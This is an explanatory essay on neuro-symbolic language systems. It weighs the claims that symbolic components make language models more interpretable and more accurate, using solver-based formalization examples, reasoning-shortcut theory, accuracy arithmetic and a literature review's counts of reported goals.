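# Interpretability and Task Performance in Neuro-Symbolic Language Systems

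## What neuro-symbolic language systems are and what is claimed for them

A neuro-symbolic language system processes ordinary language using both a neural network, which learns from examples, and a symbolic representation that people defined and can read, such as a logical formula or a graph of facts. Advocates claim that adding symbols lets people see why the system gave its answer (the interpretability claim) and makes the system more accurate on its task (the performance claim). Both claims are disputed, and papers often present evidence for one as if it settled the other.

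### The two parts and why people combine them

A neural language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its output is a probability for each token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit a large body of text. To produce a sentence, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and evaluates the function again. Between input and output, the function does arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and none of those numbers has a label such as "Ada" or "before".

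Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one. Direct solving means letting the language model reach the answer itself, with or without a chain of thought.

A symbolic representation consists of discrete, human-defined elements that combine by explicit rules. In *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022) sort the symbolic representations used in language research into four kinds: if-then rules, logic, frames (records with named slots) and semantic networks. In logic, "Not all birds can fly" becomes ¬∀x (Bird(x) → Fly(x)). A semantic network, now usually called a knowledge graph, stores facts as labeled links between entities, such as a link labeled "loves" from John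 to Mary. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is a similar graph for a single sentence. It records who does what to whom, so "John loved Mary" and "Mary was loved by John" have the same graph. Some symbolic representations can also be run through a solver, a program that derives answers from formal statements by fixed rules, and anyone who knows the rules can check each step.

The argument for combining neural networks with symbolic systems is that each can make up for the other's weaknesses. Networks handle messy language and learn from data, but they can produce false statements, and their workings are hard to interpret. Symbolic systems follow their rules exactly, but people have to write those rules, and large rule sets are slow to search. The chess program Stockfish, an example from Scientific American, pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. Belle and Marcus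 (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, give a longer list of what they see as the limits of purely neural models, including difficulty with structured reasoning, the need for data, difficulty adding expert knowledge, opacity, and the lack of any guarantee that outputs respect a constraint.

Researchers were already compiling logical rules into small neural networks in the 1990s. The success of deep learning in the 2010s revived this work because it made clear that neural networks were both powerful and opaque. Large language models then provided a general way to translate ordinary language into formal code, which earlier systems had lacked.

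Definitions of neuro-symbolic systems differ in how much contact they require between the neural and symbolic parts. Hamilton and colleagues require that one part inform the other, so a product that uses a network for one kind of data and a rule engine for another does not qualify. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, reserve the label for networks joined to components such as solvers or logical rules, and complain that authors often attach it to methods with no structured symbolic framework. Belle and Marcus leave open whether a language model that merely calls a Python interpreter qualifies.

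### Where the symbols sit

The simplest design gives the symbols to the network as input. A parser turns the question into an AMR graph, or a search program pulls relevant facts from a knowledge graph, and the language model receives the graph or facts along with the question. With x for the question, g for the graph and y for the answer, the model computes p(y | x, g), the probability of the answer given both. A person can read the graph but not see how the network uses it, and nothing in the design forces the answer to depend on g. Hamilton and colleagues call such reasoning implicit, because the network turns the symbols into lists of numbers that nobody can decompose.

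Another design builds the symbols into the network's structure or its training. A designer can split the network into modules with assigned jobs (find the people in the passage, compare two dates) and use a small program to specify how they connect. Or the designer can have the network first predict values for a list of named concepts chosen by people, and a later step compute the answer from those values alone. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes these symbols as an interpretable bottleneck. A user can trace which symbols led to which prediction, and can correct a wrong symbol and see how the prediction changes.

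Logical constraints can also go into the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes. Suppose a system must label "Jordan" as a person or a place, and exactly one label must hold. The network gives "person" a probability of 0.6 and "place" 0.3. If the two are independent, the probability that exactly one holds is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. A method called semantic loss adds the penalty −ln 0.54, about 0.62, which shrinks toward zero as the network comes to satisfy the rule. But the rule is used only during training, so nobody can inspect it in the computation of a particular answer, and Belle and Marcus note that a trained network may not obey it. For this reason, Marra and colleagues prefer to keep the symbolic component explicit where explanation is the aim. Even explicit symbols can take on meanings that nobody intended while the answers stay right, a failure called a reasoning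 shortcut.

In the remaining design the symbols are the network's output. The language model translates the problem into a formal language that a solver or interpreter can run, a step that researchers call formalization, and the solver computes the answer. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, set the pattern that many later systems follow. Their system works like this:

1. The language model reads the problem along with a description of the formal language and a few worked examples, and writes out the facts, rules and question as formal statements.
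2. A solver runs on those statements. Pan and colleagues used a different one for each type of problem: a rule engine for simple deduction, a theorem prover for first-order logic, a constraint solver for ordering puzzles, and the solver Z3 for questions from the law school admission test.
3. If the solver reports an error, the statements and the error message go back to the model, which tries again up to a fixed limit.
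4. An interpreter, either a set of rules or another call to a language model, turns the solver's output back into ordinary language.

The error loop repairs only statements that fail to run, because a statement that runs but means the wrong thing produces no error message.

Papers in this field also refer to six types of neuro-symbolic system that the computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed in a 2020 talk. Kautz published little about them beyond the talk, so other researchers have had to interpret the types themselves. The table gives a common interpretation.

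| Kautz's type | How the parts fit together | Where the symbols sit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Symbolic Neuro symbolic | Symbols go in, a network transforms them, symbols come out | Input |
| 2. Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic program is in charge and calls networks for particular decisions, as in the Go program AlphaGo | In the program that calls the network |
| 3. Neuro; Symbolic | A network turns raw input into symbols, and a symbolic reasoner works on them | Output |
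| 4. Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | Symbolic rules generate or label the data that train a network | Training |
| 5. Neuro with Symbolic as subscript | Logical rules determine the form of the network | Structure |
| 6. Neuro[Symbolic] | A network contains a symbolic reasoning engine | Structure |

On a generous reading, Type 1 includes every language model, because words are symbols. Hamilton and colleagues included only systems whose input came from one of their four kinds of representation. Type 4 fits the definition of neuro-symbolic less clearly, because the finished network may answer without any visible symbolic representation.

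### A puzzle about three talks

Ada, Ben and Cleo each give a talk, in slots 1 to 3. Cleo does not speak first, and Cleo speaks before Ben. In what order do they speak?

A person can solve this quickly. Cleo is in slot 2 or 3, and Ben comes after Cleo, so Cleo must be second, Ben third and Ada first. A solver system instead has the language model write the puzzle as formulas for a program such as Z3, which checks whether they can all be true together and finds values that make them true. In Z3's Python form, the formulas might look like this.

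```python
from z3 import *

ada, ben, cleo = Ints("ada ben cleo")
s = Solver()
for talk in (ada, ben, cleo):
    s.add(talk >= 1, talk <= 3)
s.add(Distinct(ada, ben, cleo))

s.add(cleo != 1)     # Cleo does not speak first
s.add(cleo < ben)    # Cleo speaks before Ben

print(s.check(), s.model())
```

The first lines set up three different whole numbers from 1 to 3, and the two commented lines are the puzzle. The only assignment that satisfies everything is Ada 1, Cleo 2, Ben 3. *SatLM* (2023), which has a language model write constraints in a similar style, reports that keeping the English sentences as comments made the translation more accurate. The comments also help a human reader compare each sentence with the formula beside it.

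Now suppose the model mistranslates "before" as "after" and writes one character differently:

```python
s.add(cleo > ben)    # Cleo speaks before Ben
```

The program still runs, and the solver returns one of the three orders that now satisfy the constraints (Ben, Cleo, Ada; Ben, Ada, Cleo; and Ada, Ben, Cleo). All three are wrong. The solver can also prove that Ben does not speak last, because Ben's slot is lower than Cleo's and Cleo's is at most 3, so Ben's is at most 2. This conclusion is false, even though each step is valid and the derivation is as short and clean as the correct one.

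*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) catalogues this standard formalization error as wrong argument order, R(b, a) for R(a, b), alongside wrong quantifiers, dropped conditions and invented premises. In one of the paper's real cases, the question concerned a design by Max, meaning one that Max created, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 formalized it as a design that Max adores. The system answered "true" when the right answer was "false".

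Some errors can be detected by checking how many solutions a program has. The documentation of Z3 explains how to look for another solution by forbidding the one just found and running the solver again. If a puzzle should have only one solution, finding a second suggests that the program is wrong. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related check on a larger scale. Its system generates several programs for each problem, discards any that leaves no possible answer or more than one, and takes a vote among the rest. This check would catch the "after" version of the puzzle on the question about the full order, but not on the yes-or-no question about Ben, where the faulty program yields exactly one answer, "no".

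### What would count as evidence for each claim

Hamilton and colleagues list five goals of the field: interpretability, reasoning, learning from less data, transfer to new domains, and generalization beyond the training data. The last four mostly concern accuracy under some condition, such as with few examples or on unfamiliar problems, so they belong to the performance claim rather than the interpretability claim.

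Testing the performance claim means running the same model on the same problems with and without the symbolic component and counting the correct answers. The comparison should be with direct solving at its best, which today means a reasoning model with room to write a long chain of thought. Pan and colleagues reported an average improvement of 18.4% over chain of thought, but they used models from 2023.

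Even this simple comparison has traps. For a system that relies wholly on its solver, and counts as wrong whenever no usable program results, accuracy is a product:

accuracy = (share of problems with a usable program) × (share of those answered correctly)

A system that produces usable programs for 80% of problems and gets 90% of those right would score 72% overall, below a direct solver that scores 75%. Reporting only the 90% would hide this. Many systems also fall back on chain of thought when the solver fails, so their scores include answers that chain of thought produced. This can change which method scores higher. In the GPT-4 results that Ni and colleagues list for the law school test, Logic-LM scored 43.04% with the fallback and 19.56% without it, while chain of thought alone scored 35.06%.

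The interpretability claim depends on what counts as a good explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew the distinction that most later work uses, between faithful and plausible explanations. A faithful explanation describes the computation that produced the answer, while a plausible one is convincing to people, whether or not it is faithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model reached it, and would be better off with no explanation.

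Advocates argue that solver systems are faithful by design. Let x be the question, y the answer, and z the text or code that comes between them. With chain of thought, the model writes z and then produces the answer from p(y | x, z). Because x remains in the context, the answer may come straight from the question. With a solver, y = S(z), where S is the solver's fixed procedure. The solver never receives the question, so the answer can depend only on the program z. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines perfect step-by-step reasoning as having a final step that depends on the written reasoning alone, and notes that a consistent chain of thought does not show that this condition holds. The model may have produced the chain to fit an answer it would have given anyway.

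*Moxia* (2026), a system for mathematical questions, takes the argument to its extreme. In one counting problem, the language model supplies two numbers, n = 7 and k = 3, and a separate routine does all the mathematics and records its steps. The explanation page can show only what is in that record. *SymbolLKG* (2026) uses stronger language, calling the interpretability of its solver output "fundamentally unattainable" through standard chain of thought.

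The argument is sound, but it covers only the step from the program to the answer. In the "after" version of the puzzle, the solver's derivation faithfully explains a wrong answer. It shows which constraint led to the error, but not why the network wrote ">" instead of "<". Marra and colleagues concede the same point about explicit symbols in general. Worse, the language model could work out the order by itself and write `s.add(ada == 1, cleo == 2, ben == 3)`. The solver would confirm it and the derivation would be faithful, but a reader would learn nothing about why Ada goes first.

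(The word "faithful" has a second use here that causes endless confusion. Kim and colleagues call a formalization faithful when it preserves the meaning of the English, and stress that a valid proof can rest on an unfaithful one. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) measures the difference in planning tasks, as the share of outputs that the solver can solve minus the share that are also true to the task. That is faithfulness to the question. It bears on accuracy first of all, and a system can have it without giving a faithful explanation, or the reverse.)

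Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody tests it, and that such systems should face the same tests as explanations extracted from ordinary models afterwards. The most direct is an intervention test, which changes a supposed cause inside the system, such as the order of two names in the graph or whether a named concept is true, and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. If the answer stays the same when the explanation predicts a change, the explanation is not faithful. No single test is conclusive, however. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, since different tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

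Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot replace intervention tests, which check whether the explanation is true of the system. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works. But the interpretability claim also requires that people can see why the system gave its answer, so a faithful derivation of four hundred lines that nobody can follow does not meet it either. Supporting the claim takes both intervention tests and studies showing that users can benefit from the explanation.

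Assessing the interpretability of neuro-symbolic systems also requires comparing them with two alternatives. The first is plain chain of thought, which people can read without any training in logic and which requires no extra engineering. The second is a set of tools for studying a trained network from outside. Researchers can search for circuits, the small sets of internal components that a behavior depends on, or train a replacement model, which imitates the network's internal computation with parts that are easier to read. These tools work without symbols in the system's design, so they could undermine the argument that symbols are necessary for understanding. Marra and colleagues treat them as a complement to neuro-symbolic systems, since anyone who wants to know why the network wrote a symbol such as ">" will need them even when a solver handles the remaining steps.

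## Theoretical arguments for and against the two claims

### The bottleneck argument

The main theoretical argument for the interpretability claim is that explicit symbols form a bottleneck, because the answer has to pass through them. Suppose a company wants to flag any contract that mentions late delivery or a defect. A network reads the contract and gives a probability for each of these two concepts, and a fixed rule flags the contract if at least one of them holds. With x for the text, c for the concept values and y for the answer, the system computes

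p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) × p(c | x), summed over all values of c

The text x appears only in the last factor, so it can influence the answer only through the concepts.

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to late delivery and 0.2 to a defect, and the system treats the two as independent. The probability of a flag is then 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, nearly all of it due to late delivery. A lawyer who reads the contract and finds nothing about late delivery can set that concept to 0, which lowers the probability of a flag to 0.2. Marra and colleagues add that developers can retrain the network on such corrections so that it stops repeating the mistake.

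They attach two conditions to the argument. The symbolic reasoning must be bounded in complexity, and the network and its users must attach the same meanings to the symbols. The first condition is in tension with the performance claim, because the same paper recommends solvers partly for their ability to reason over millions of variables, which no human can do. Nobody can follow a derivation on that scale, even though it passes through a bottleneck, so a solver's trace may be least useful as an explanation on the problems where the solver helps most.

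Like a solver's derivation, the trace begins at the symbols, so it shows that the 0.9 for late delivery led to the flag but not how the network computed the 0.9.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Shared meaning is the harder condition to meet. Developers usually train these systems on final answers alone, because paying people to annotate every concept is expensive. The company in the example would have contracts labeled only "flag" or "don't flag". A network that reports every defect as late delivery would get all of those labels right.

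Let g be the true concepts in a contract, β the rule that turns concepts into a label, and α the remapping from the true concepts to the ones that the network reports. A reasoning shortcut is a remapping that changes at least one concept state but leaves every label in the training data unchanged:

α(g) ≠ g for some g, but β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows how to count these remappings. A contract can be in four states: neither concept, late delivery only, defect only, or both. Each state could map to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 remappings. "Neither" must map to itself, or the label changes. Each of the three flagged states can map to any flagged state, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings fit every label. One of them is the intended reading and the other 26 are shortcuts. Collecting more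 labeled contracts does not rule out the shortcuts, because all 27 remappings give the correct label for every possible contract.

The number grows quickly. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives the general rule that a label shared by M concept states multiplies the number by M to the power M. With four concepts joined by "or", 15 states share the label "flag", so the number is multiplied by 15¹⁵, which is more than 400 quadrillion.

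A shortcut leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the explanation misleading. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians, and whose network reports pedestrians as red lights. The car stops correctly for a pedestrian, but its explanation is that the light was red. This trace is faithful to the symbolic computation, because the rule did use the symbol "red light", but it will mislead anyone who reads it. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the symbols mean what their names suggest. The error matters when someone reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency and that, using these concepts, would drive at pedestrians.

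Extra supervision can remove the shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues analyzed several remedies in general terms, and these remedies apply to the contract rule as follows.

| What the developer adds | Remappings that still fit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| A requirement to keep different states distinct, as when the network must also reconstruct its input | 6 |
| Annotations for late delivery only | 4 |
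| A second task whose label is "yes" only if both concepts hold | 4 |
| Annotations for both concepts, covering every flagged state | 1 |

Telling the three flagged states apart would take two more well-chosen yes-or-no tasks, because one would split them into only two groups.

Marconato and colleagues also tried restricting the network's structure so that it processes each concept separately. On a small logic task with complete training data, all the near-optimal models they trained learned shortcuts without this restriction, and none did with it. Concepts are easier to process separately when each has its own image than when one contract mentions both late delivery and a defect. On real driving scenes, a system trained without concept annotations had F1 scores, which penalize both false reports and missed cases, of 71.4 out of 100 for its decisions and 39.4 for its concepts. Concept annotations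 raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the decision score to 68.2. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) adds that existing remedies that don't use annotations work only in limited settings.

A developer can at least check the rules for shortcuts in advance. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, built a program that does this when each network output should match exactly one concept. They proved that the problem is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large set of rules. They also found that the number of annotations needed grows only logarithmically in favorable cases, but that in the worst case every ambiguous output needs one.

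Failing that, a system could express uncertainty about which concept applies. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) sets the target of equal probability for every concept state that the data cannot distinguish. For a flagged contract, this means 1/3 each for late delivery only, defect only and both, so each concept has a probability of 2/3. A system that treats the concepts as independent cannot represent this, because with those probabilities it would give "neither" a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which conflicts with the flag. To fit the label perfectly, it must assign probability 1 to at least one concept, with no evidence for which. Marra and colleagues answer that independence is a modeling choice, and that other neuro-symbolic models let concepts depend on each other.

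Most of this theory assumes a network that learns its concepts from the labels and is flexible enough to learn any mapping. A language model asked "Does this contract mention late delivery?" has already learned how people use the phrase, so it seems unlikely to replace the concept's meaning entirely with another. Marra and colleagues warn that concepts taken from pretrained models can carry over those models' errors. Still, shortcuts are mainly a risk for systems that learn their symbols from final answers, and only tests on a particular system can show whether its concepts have kept their meaning.

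### Generative interpretability

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, extends the bottleneck argument into a requirement for language models that act as agents, whose output may be a payment rather than a sentence. Tools that study a trained network from outside can explain such an output afterwards, but Yang argues that they cannot reliably change what the model does. Yang's alternative, generative interpretability, is a property of a model's architecture. While computing a single output, the model must expose intermediate checkpoints that people can understand without a separate tool, and changing a checkpoint's value must change the computation that follows. In Yang's example, a system that handles refund requests has a checkpoint for the refund amount, where a person can inspect the figure and intervene.

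Yang compares approaches along two axes: when people can read the model's state, and where the readable parts are.

| Approach | When people can read it | Where the readable parts are |
|---|---|---|
| Fully readable models, such as decision trees | Before the model runs | Throughout |
| Neuro-symbolic models | During the run | Several interior checkpoints |
| Concept bottleneck models | During the run | One interior checkpoint |
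| Language models with chain of thought | During the run | Input and output only |
| Tools applied to a trained network | After the run | Outside the model |

Yang argues that anything weaker than several interior checkpoints is insufficient. An explanation produced after the run comes too late to prevent an unsafe output. A chain of thought is text the model has already produced, so an auditor can reject a bad step but cannot trace it to the computation that caused it, and the text may not be faithful to that computation. A single checkpoint shows the computation at only one of its many steps. The objection about lateness is weaker than it looks, since a developer can hold back an output until someone has checked it. The better argument is that an auditor needs to find and correct the cause of an unsafe output.

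Yang also rejects the stronger demand that people be able to read the whole network, because it would reduce the network's capacity. A space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Networks can use these to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. If every direction had to stand for one named concept, the number of concepts would fall from exponential to linear in d.

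The same argument counts against neuro-symbolic systems, whose lists of named concepts are even shorter. A bottleneck with only two concepts cannot flag a contract for a missed payment if neither concept covers it, even when the text clearly mentions one. Yang replies that only the checkpoints have to be readable, so the rest of the network can store knowledge efficiently. This only partly answers the objection, because if all the information must pass through a checkpoint, the system loses whatever the checkpoint's vocabulary cannot express. If some information can go around the checkpoint, the answer may depend on things that the checkpoint does not show.

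Shortcuts are also a problem for the definition. Yang calls symbolic representations "human-understandable by construction", but a system's construction can guarantee only that changing a checkpoint affects what follows, not that the symbol "late delivery" stands for late delivery.

Yang acknowledges three unsolved obstacles to building such models at the scale of today's language models:

- **Vocabulary.** Nobody has a symbolic system as broad as the range of subjects that a language model covers. Experts on the Cyc project started building one in the 1980s, and Yang reports that the project has paused in recent years. Yang's own plan is to merge and extend existing symbolic systems using data.
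- **Integration.** Existing designs mostly follow a fixed workflow for one task, and Yang doubts that there is an easy general pattern.
- **Division of labor.** Some knowledge is a matter of degree, such as whether two words are near-synonyms, and suits a network. Other knowledge is exact, such as the syntax of a formal language, and suits symbols. "Late delivery" involves both, since a contract may give a date or may say "within a reasonable time".

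### Whether interpretability must cost accuracy

The capacity argument is a recent version of the older claim that interpretability and accuracy conflict. In the essay *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) concluded that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." Breiman compared single decision trees, which people can read as flowcharts, with random forests, which take a vote among many trees. Forests cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% on a dataset of letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% on one about breast cancer, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on one about diabetes. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F and an A+.

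Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Rudin's main evidence concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of past crimes. Three rules using just those two features predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use and that takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those improved the predictions significantly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also finds no evidence of a general trade-off, but says that making a model very small almost always reduces its accuracy.

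In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, a later reply to Breiman, Rudin (2025) explains why simple models can do so well. When outcomes are noisy, many models fit the data about equally well, and with so many, some are likely to be simple. This explanation depends on noise, but Rudin classes language as a non-noisy problem, one where the input determines the answer, and acknowledges that enormously complex neural networks dominate it.

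Rudin is right that the trade-off between interpretability and performance is not inevitable, but this gives little support to neuro-symbolic language systems. Rudin's models can fit on an index card, whereas connecting a language model to a solver does not remove any of the model's weights.

Interpretability may also have drawbacks other than lost accuracy. In *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026) built a system that learns readable rules and network weights together. Its median performance approached 100%, but a purely neural system did about as well with less computation. Thoma et al. therefore measure the trade-off for interpretability in extra computing and training time.

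### Built-in knowledge and growing computing power

Symbols might also make a system more accurate. Marra and colleagues hypothesize that giving a network rules in advance leaves it less to learn, so a smaller network might learn the task from fewer examples. They also warn that wrong or overly strict rules can worsen performance.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a historical reason to expect such gains to fade. In chess, massive search beat programs built on human understanding of the game, and search combined with learning later did the same in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that improve with more computation eventually overtake methods that rely on human knowledge. In his view, built-in knowledge helps at first, but the gains level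 off and the knowledge can get in the way of further progress. *Scientific American* reports that Sutton still holds this view and applies it to adding hand-crafted symbolic elements to neural networks.

But Sutton names learning and search as two methods that keep improving with more computation, and a solver is a search program. In a system like Logic-LM, people supply a general-purpose logic and a solver, and the language model has learned to translate problems into that logic. Chess programs also had the exact rules of the game built in. Sutton's argument is much stronger against large bodies of hand-written knowledge, such as Cyc, than against solvers.

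*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) supports a similar division. It compares prompting a large general-purpose model for the symbols with two methods for training specialized networks to supply them. The advantage of the specialized networks shrank as the general-purpose models grew. This is Sutton's pattern, but it affects only the network that supplies the symbols, and the symbolic program that uses them remains.

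Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a hard reading of the bitter lesson, that scale is all anyone needs, from a soft reading, that methods relying on human knowledge have lost in the past. The historical examples support the soft reading, which does not settle what will happen with solvers. Sutton's historical argument also concerns performance, so even if it is right, people might accept lower accuracy in return for a system they can inspect. His claim that the contents of minds are too complex for simple built-in concepts does bear on interpretability. If so, any short list of named concepts will leave out much of what a capable system uses.

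Scientific American also reports a more technical objection from the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. A common worry is that training reduces error through small adjustments, while a solver's output jumps from one value to another. Marra and colleagues consider this a misconception, because only the network has to be adjustable in small steps. For example, a symbolic program can work out which concept values would have led to the right answer, and the network can then train on those values.

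### When a solver should beat direct solving

A solver follows its rules exactly, so in a solver system most of the risk lies in the translation. Suppose a problem has n constraints, and the language model translates each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others. The whole translation is then right with probability qⁿ. For q = 0.99 and n = 30, this is about 0.74. If direct solving has an accuracy of 0.60, the solver system wins by 14 percentage points. If direct solving has an accuracy of 0.80, the solver system loses by 6 points, even though it translates 99% of constraints correctly. (Rudin uses the same arithmetic against COMPAS: if clerks mistype 1% of its inputs, more than half of all forms will contain an error.)

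Setting qⁿ equal to the direct accuracy d gives the break-even point, q = d^(1/n).

| Direct accuracy | q needed to break even with 30 constraints | Largest number of constraints at which q = 0.99 still wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.983 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 0.993 | 22 |

This calculation holds direct accuracy fixed, although direct solving also gets harder as the reasoning gets longer. If direct solving takes m steps, each correct with probability r, and any wrong step spoils the answer, its accuracy is rᵐ. When errors are rare, the solver system is more accurate roughly when the expected number of translation errors, n(1 − q), is smaller than the expected number of reasoning errors, m(1 − r). With one reasoning error per thousand steps, direct accuracy is about 0.82 for 200 steps and 0.37 for 1,000. A solver should therefore help most with problems that can be stated briefly but take many steps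 to solve, such as hard scheduling puzzles. Better language models should raise both q and r, so model improvements alone don't favor either method.

Translation errors may not be independent either. A model that misreads one word may get every constraint containing it wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer problems. If the model translates 99% of constraints correctly and each problem has 30, the share of problems translated without error could be anywhere from 0.70, if no problem has more than one error, to 0.99, if every faulty problem has all its constraints wrong. That range is entirely above 0.60 but includes 0.80, so the comparison with the stronger direct solver depends on how the errors cluster.

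A faulty translation can also give the right answer, by luck or because the faulty constraint did not matter. If this happens in 23% of faulty translations, the solver system matches a direct accuracy of 0.80. That rate is easy to reach on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing is right half the time. These answers would raise the system's score even though the formulas behind them were wrong.

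The calculation also leaves out several practical matters. Some programs fail to run, some solvers time out, and some problems depend on common knowledge that is missing from the text. However, a system can retry after an error message or take a vote among several programs.

It also leaves out the user, who might read the formulas and correct them. For the solver system to match a direct accuracy of 0.80, the user would need to correct about 26% of the mistranslated constraints without introducing new errors. Correcting half of them would raise the system's accuracy from 0.74 to 0.86. Interpretability would then improve performance, but only because the user understood the formulas well enough to find the mistakes.

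## Reviews of published studies and surveys of researchers

Theory can suggest when symbols should help. To estimate how often they actually do, researchers review the literature, collecting published systems and counting what their builders report. For language systems, the review by Hamilton and colleagues, which first appeared in 2022, addresses this question most directly.

### What Hamilton and colleagues counted

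The reviewers searched for papers that paired a neural term such as "deep learning" with a symbolic term such as "logic", and got 21,462 results. They kept the 1,902 from highly ranked publishers. Two researchers screened these independently and agreed only modestly, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then wrote a shared glossary, skimmed the full text of all 1,902 papers and settled their disagreements in person. This left 181 papers, which a close reading cut to 59.

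The review included only studies that built a new architecture taking text as input. It excluded theoretical papers and pipelines assembled from existing models. The 59 studies appeared between 2018 and 2021, so the results describe an older generation of systems and don't cover any like Logic-LM, which connects an existing language model to existing solvers.

The researchers recorded which of the field's five goals, such as interpretability and learning from less data, each study reported meeting. A study's "promise score" is the number of goals it reported meeting, from zero to five.

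This rule matters most for interpretability, because authors can claim interpretability from the design alone. Hamilton and colleagues quote Bianchi and colleagues, who credit their system with "high explainability" because it is grounded in first-order logic. Hamilton and colleagues also describe a medical diagnosis system by Jiang and colleagues whose hidden layers count as interpretable because each node stands for a logic expression. Both claims are versions of the bottleneck argument and may be right, but a "yes" in the review means only that somebody made the argument, whether or not anyone tested it.

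Filip Ilievski, one of three referees whose reports the journal published, objected in both rounds to the scoring in the review by Hamilton and colleagues. Commenting on the revised version, Ilievski complained of "a big gap between attempting and succeeding" and asked whether success would mean beating purely neural and purely symbolic methods or getting everything right on some task. The other two referees recommended acceptance, and the journal published the review in 2024 with the scoring rule unchanged. Hamilton and colleagues themselves say that the promise score does not judge the success of any particular study, and that many of the studies were not aiming at these goals.

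The scores can also be too low, since a paper may describe an interpretable system without mentioning interpretability. At least one entry is odd. The review marks *Adaptable and Interpretable Neural Memory Over Symbolic Knowledge* (Verga et al., 2021) "no" for interpretability, despite its title.

### How often authors claimed each goal

The study-by-study results add up to 96 goals met out of a possible 295, or about a third. Twelve studies met none. The review's short answer to whether the field is keeping its promises is "we are not there yet".

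Twenty of the 59 studies (34%) reported interpretability, a low share for something that advocates present as a main reason to use symbols. The share was higher, about 48%, among studies with explicit reasoning, where the system applies rules or logic during or after training instead of leaving all the reasoning implicit in the network. Question answering was the most common task, and the review called it "somewhat disappointing" that interpretability was not a more prominent goal there, since people who receive an answer might hope to learn the reason for it.

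Across all five goals, studies with explicit reasoning met 51 of a possible 135 (37.8%) and those with implicit reasoning met 53 of 180 (29.4%). The gap is small, since at the implicit rate the explicit studies would have met about 40 goals, or 11 fewer. Four studies used both kinds of reasoning and are counted in both groups.

Hamilton and colleagues expected systems to reach the other four goals through reasoning, but they did not find this. The table below breaks down their results by whether a study reported reasoning.

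| Goal | All 59 studies | The 34 that reported reasoning | The other 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 20 (34%) | 15 (44%) | 5 (20%) |
| Less training data | 15 (25%) | 7 (21%) | 8 (32%) |
| Generalization | 15 (25%) | 7 (21%) | 8 (32%) |
| Transfer | 12 (20%) | 7 (21%) | 5 (20%) |

Authors who said that their system performs reasoning were about twice as likely as other authors to call their system interpretable, but no more likely overall to report the other three goals, which concern performance benefits that reasoning was supposed to bring.

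Of the 20 studies that reported interpretability, 12 (60%) also reported at least one of the three performance goals, compared with 14 of the other 39 (36%). Interpretable designs may generalize better, or researchers who make one ambitious claim may be more inclined to make another. Counting claims cannot distinguish between these explanations.

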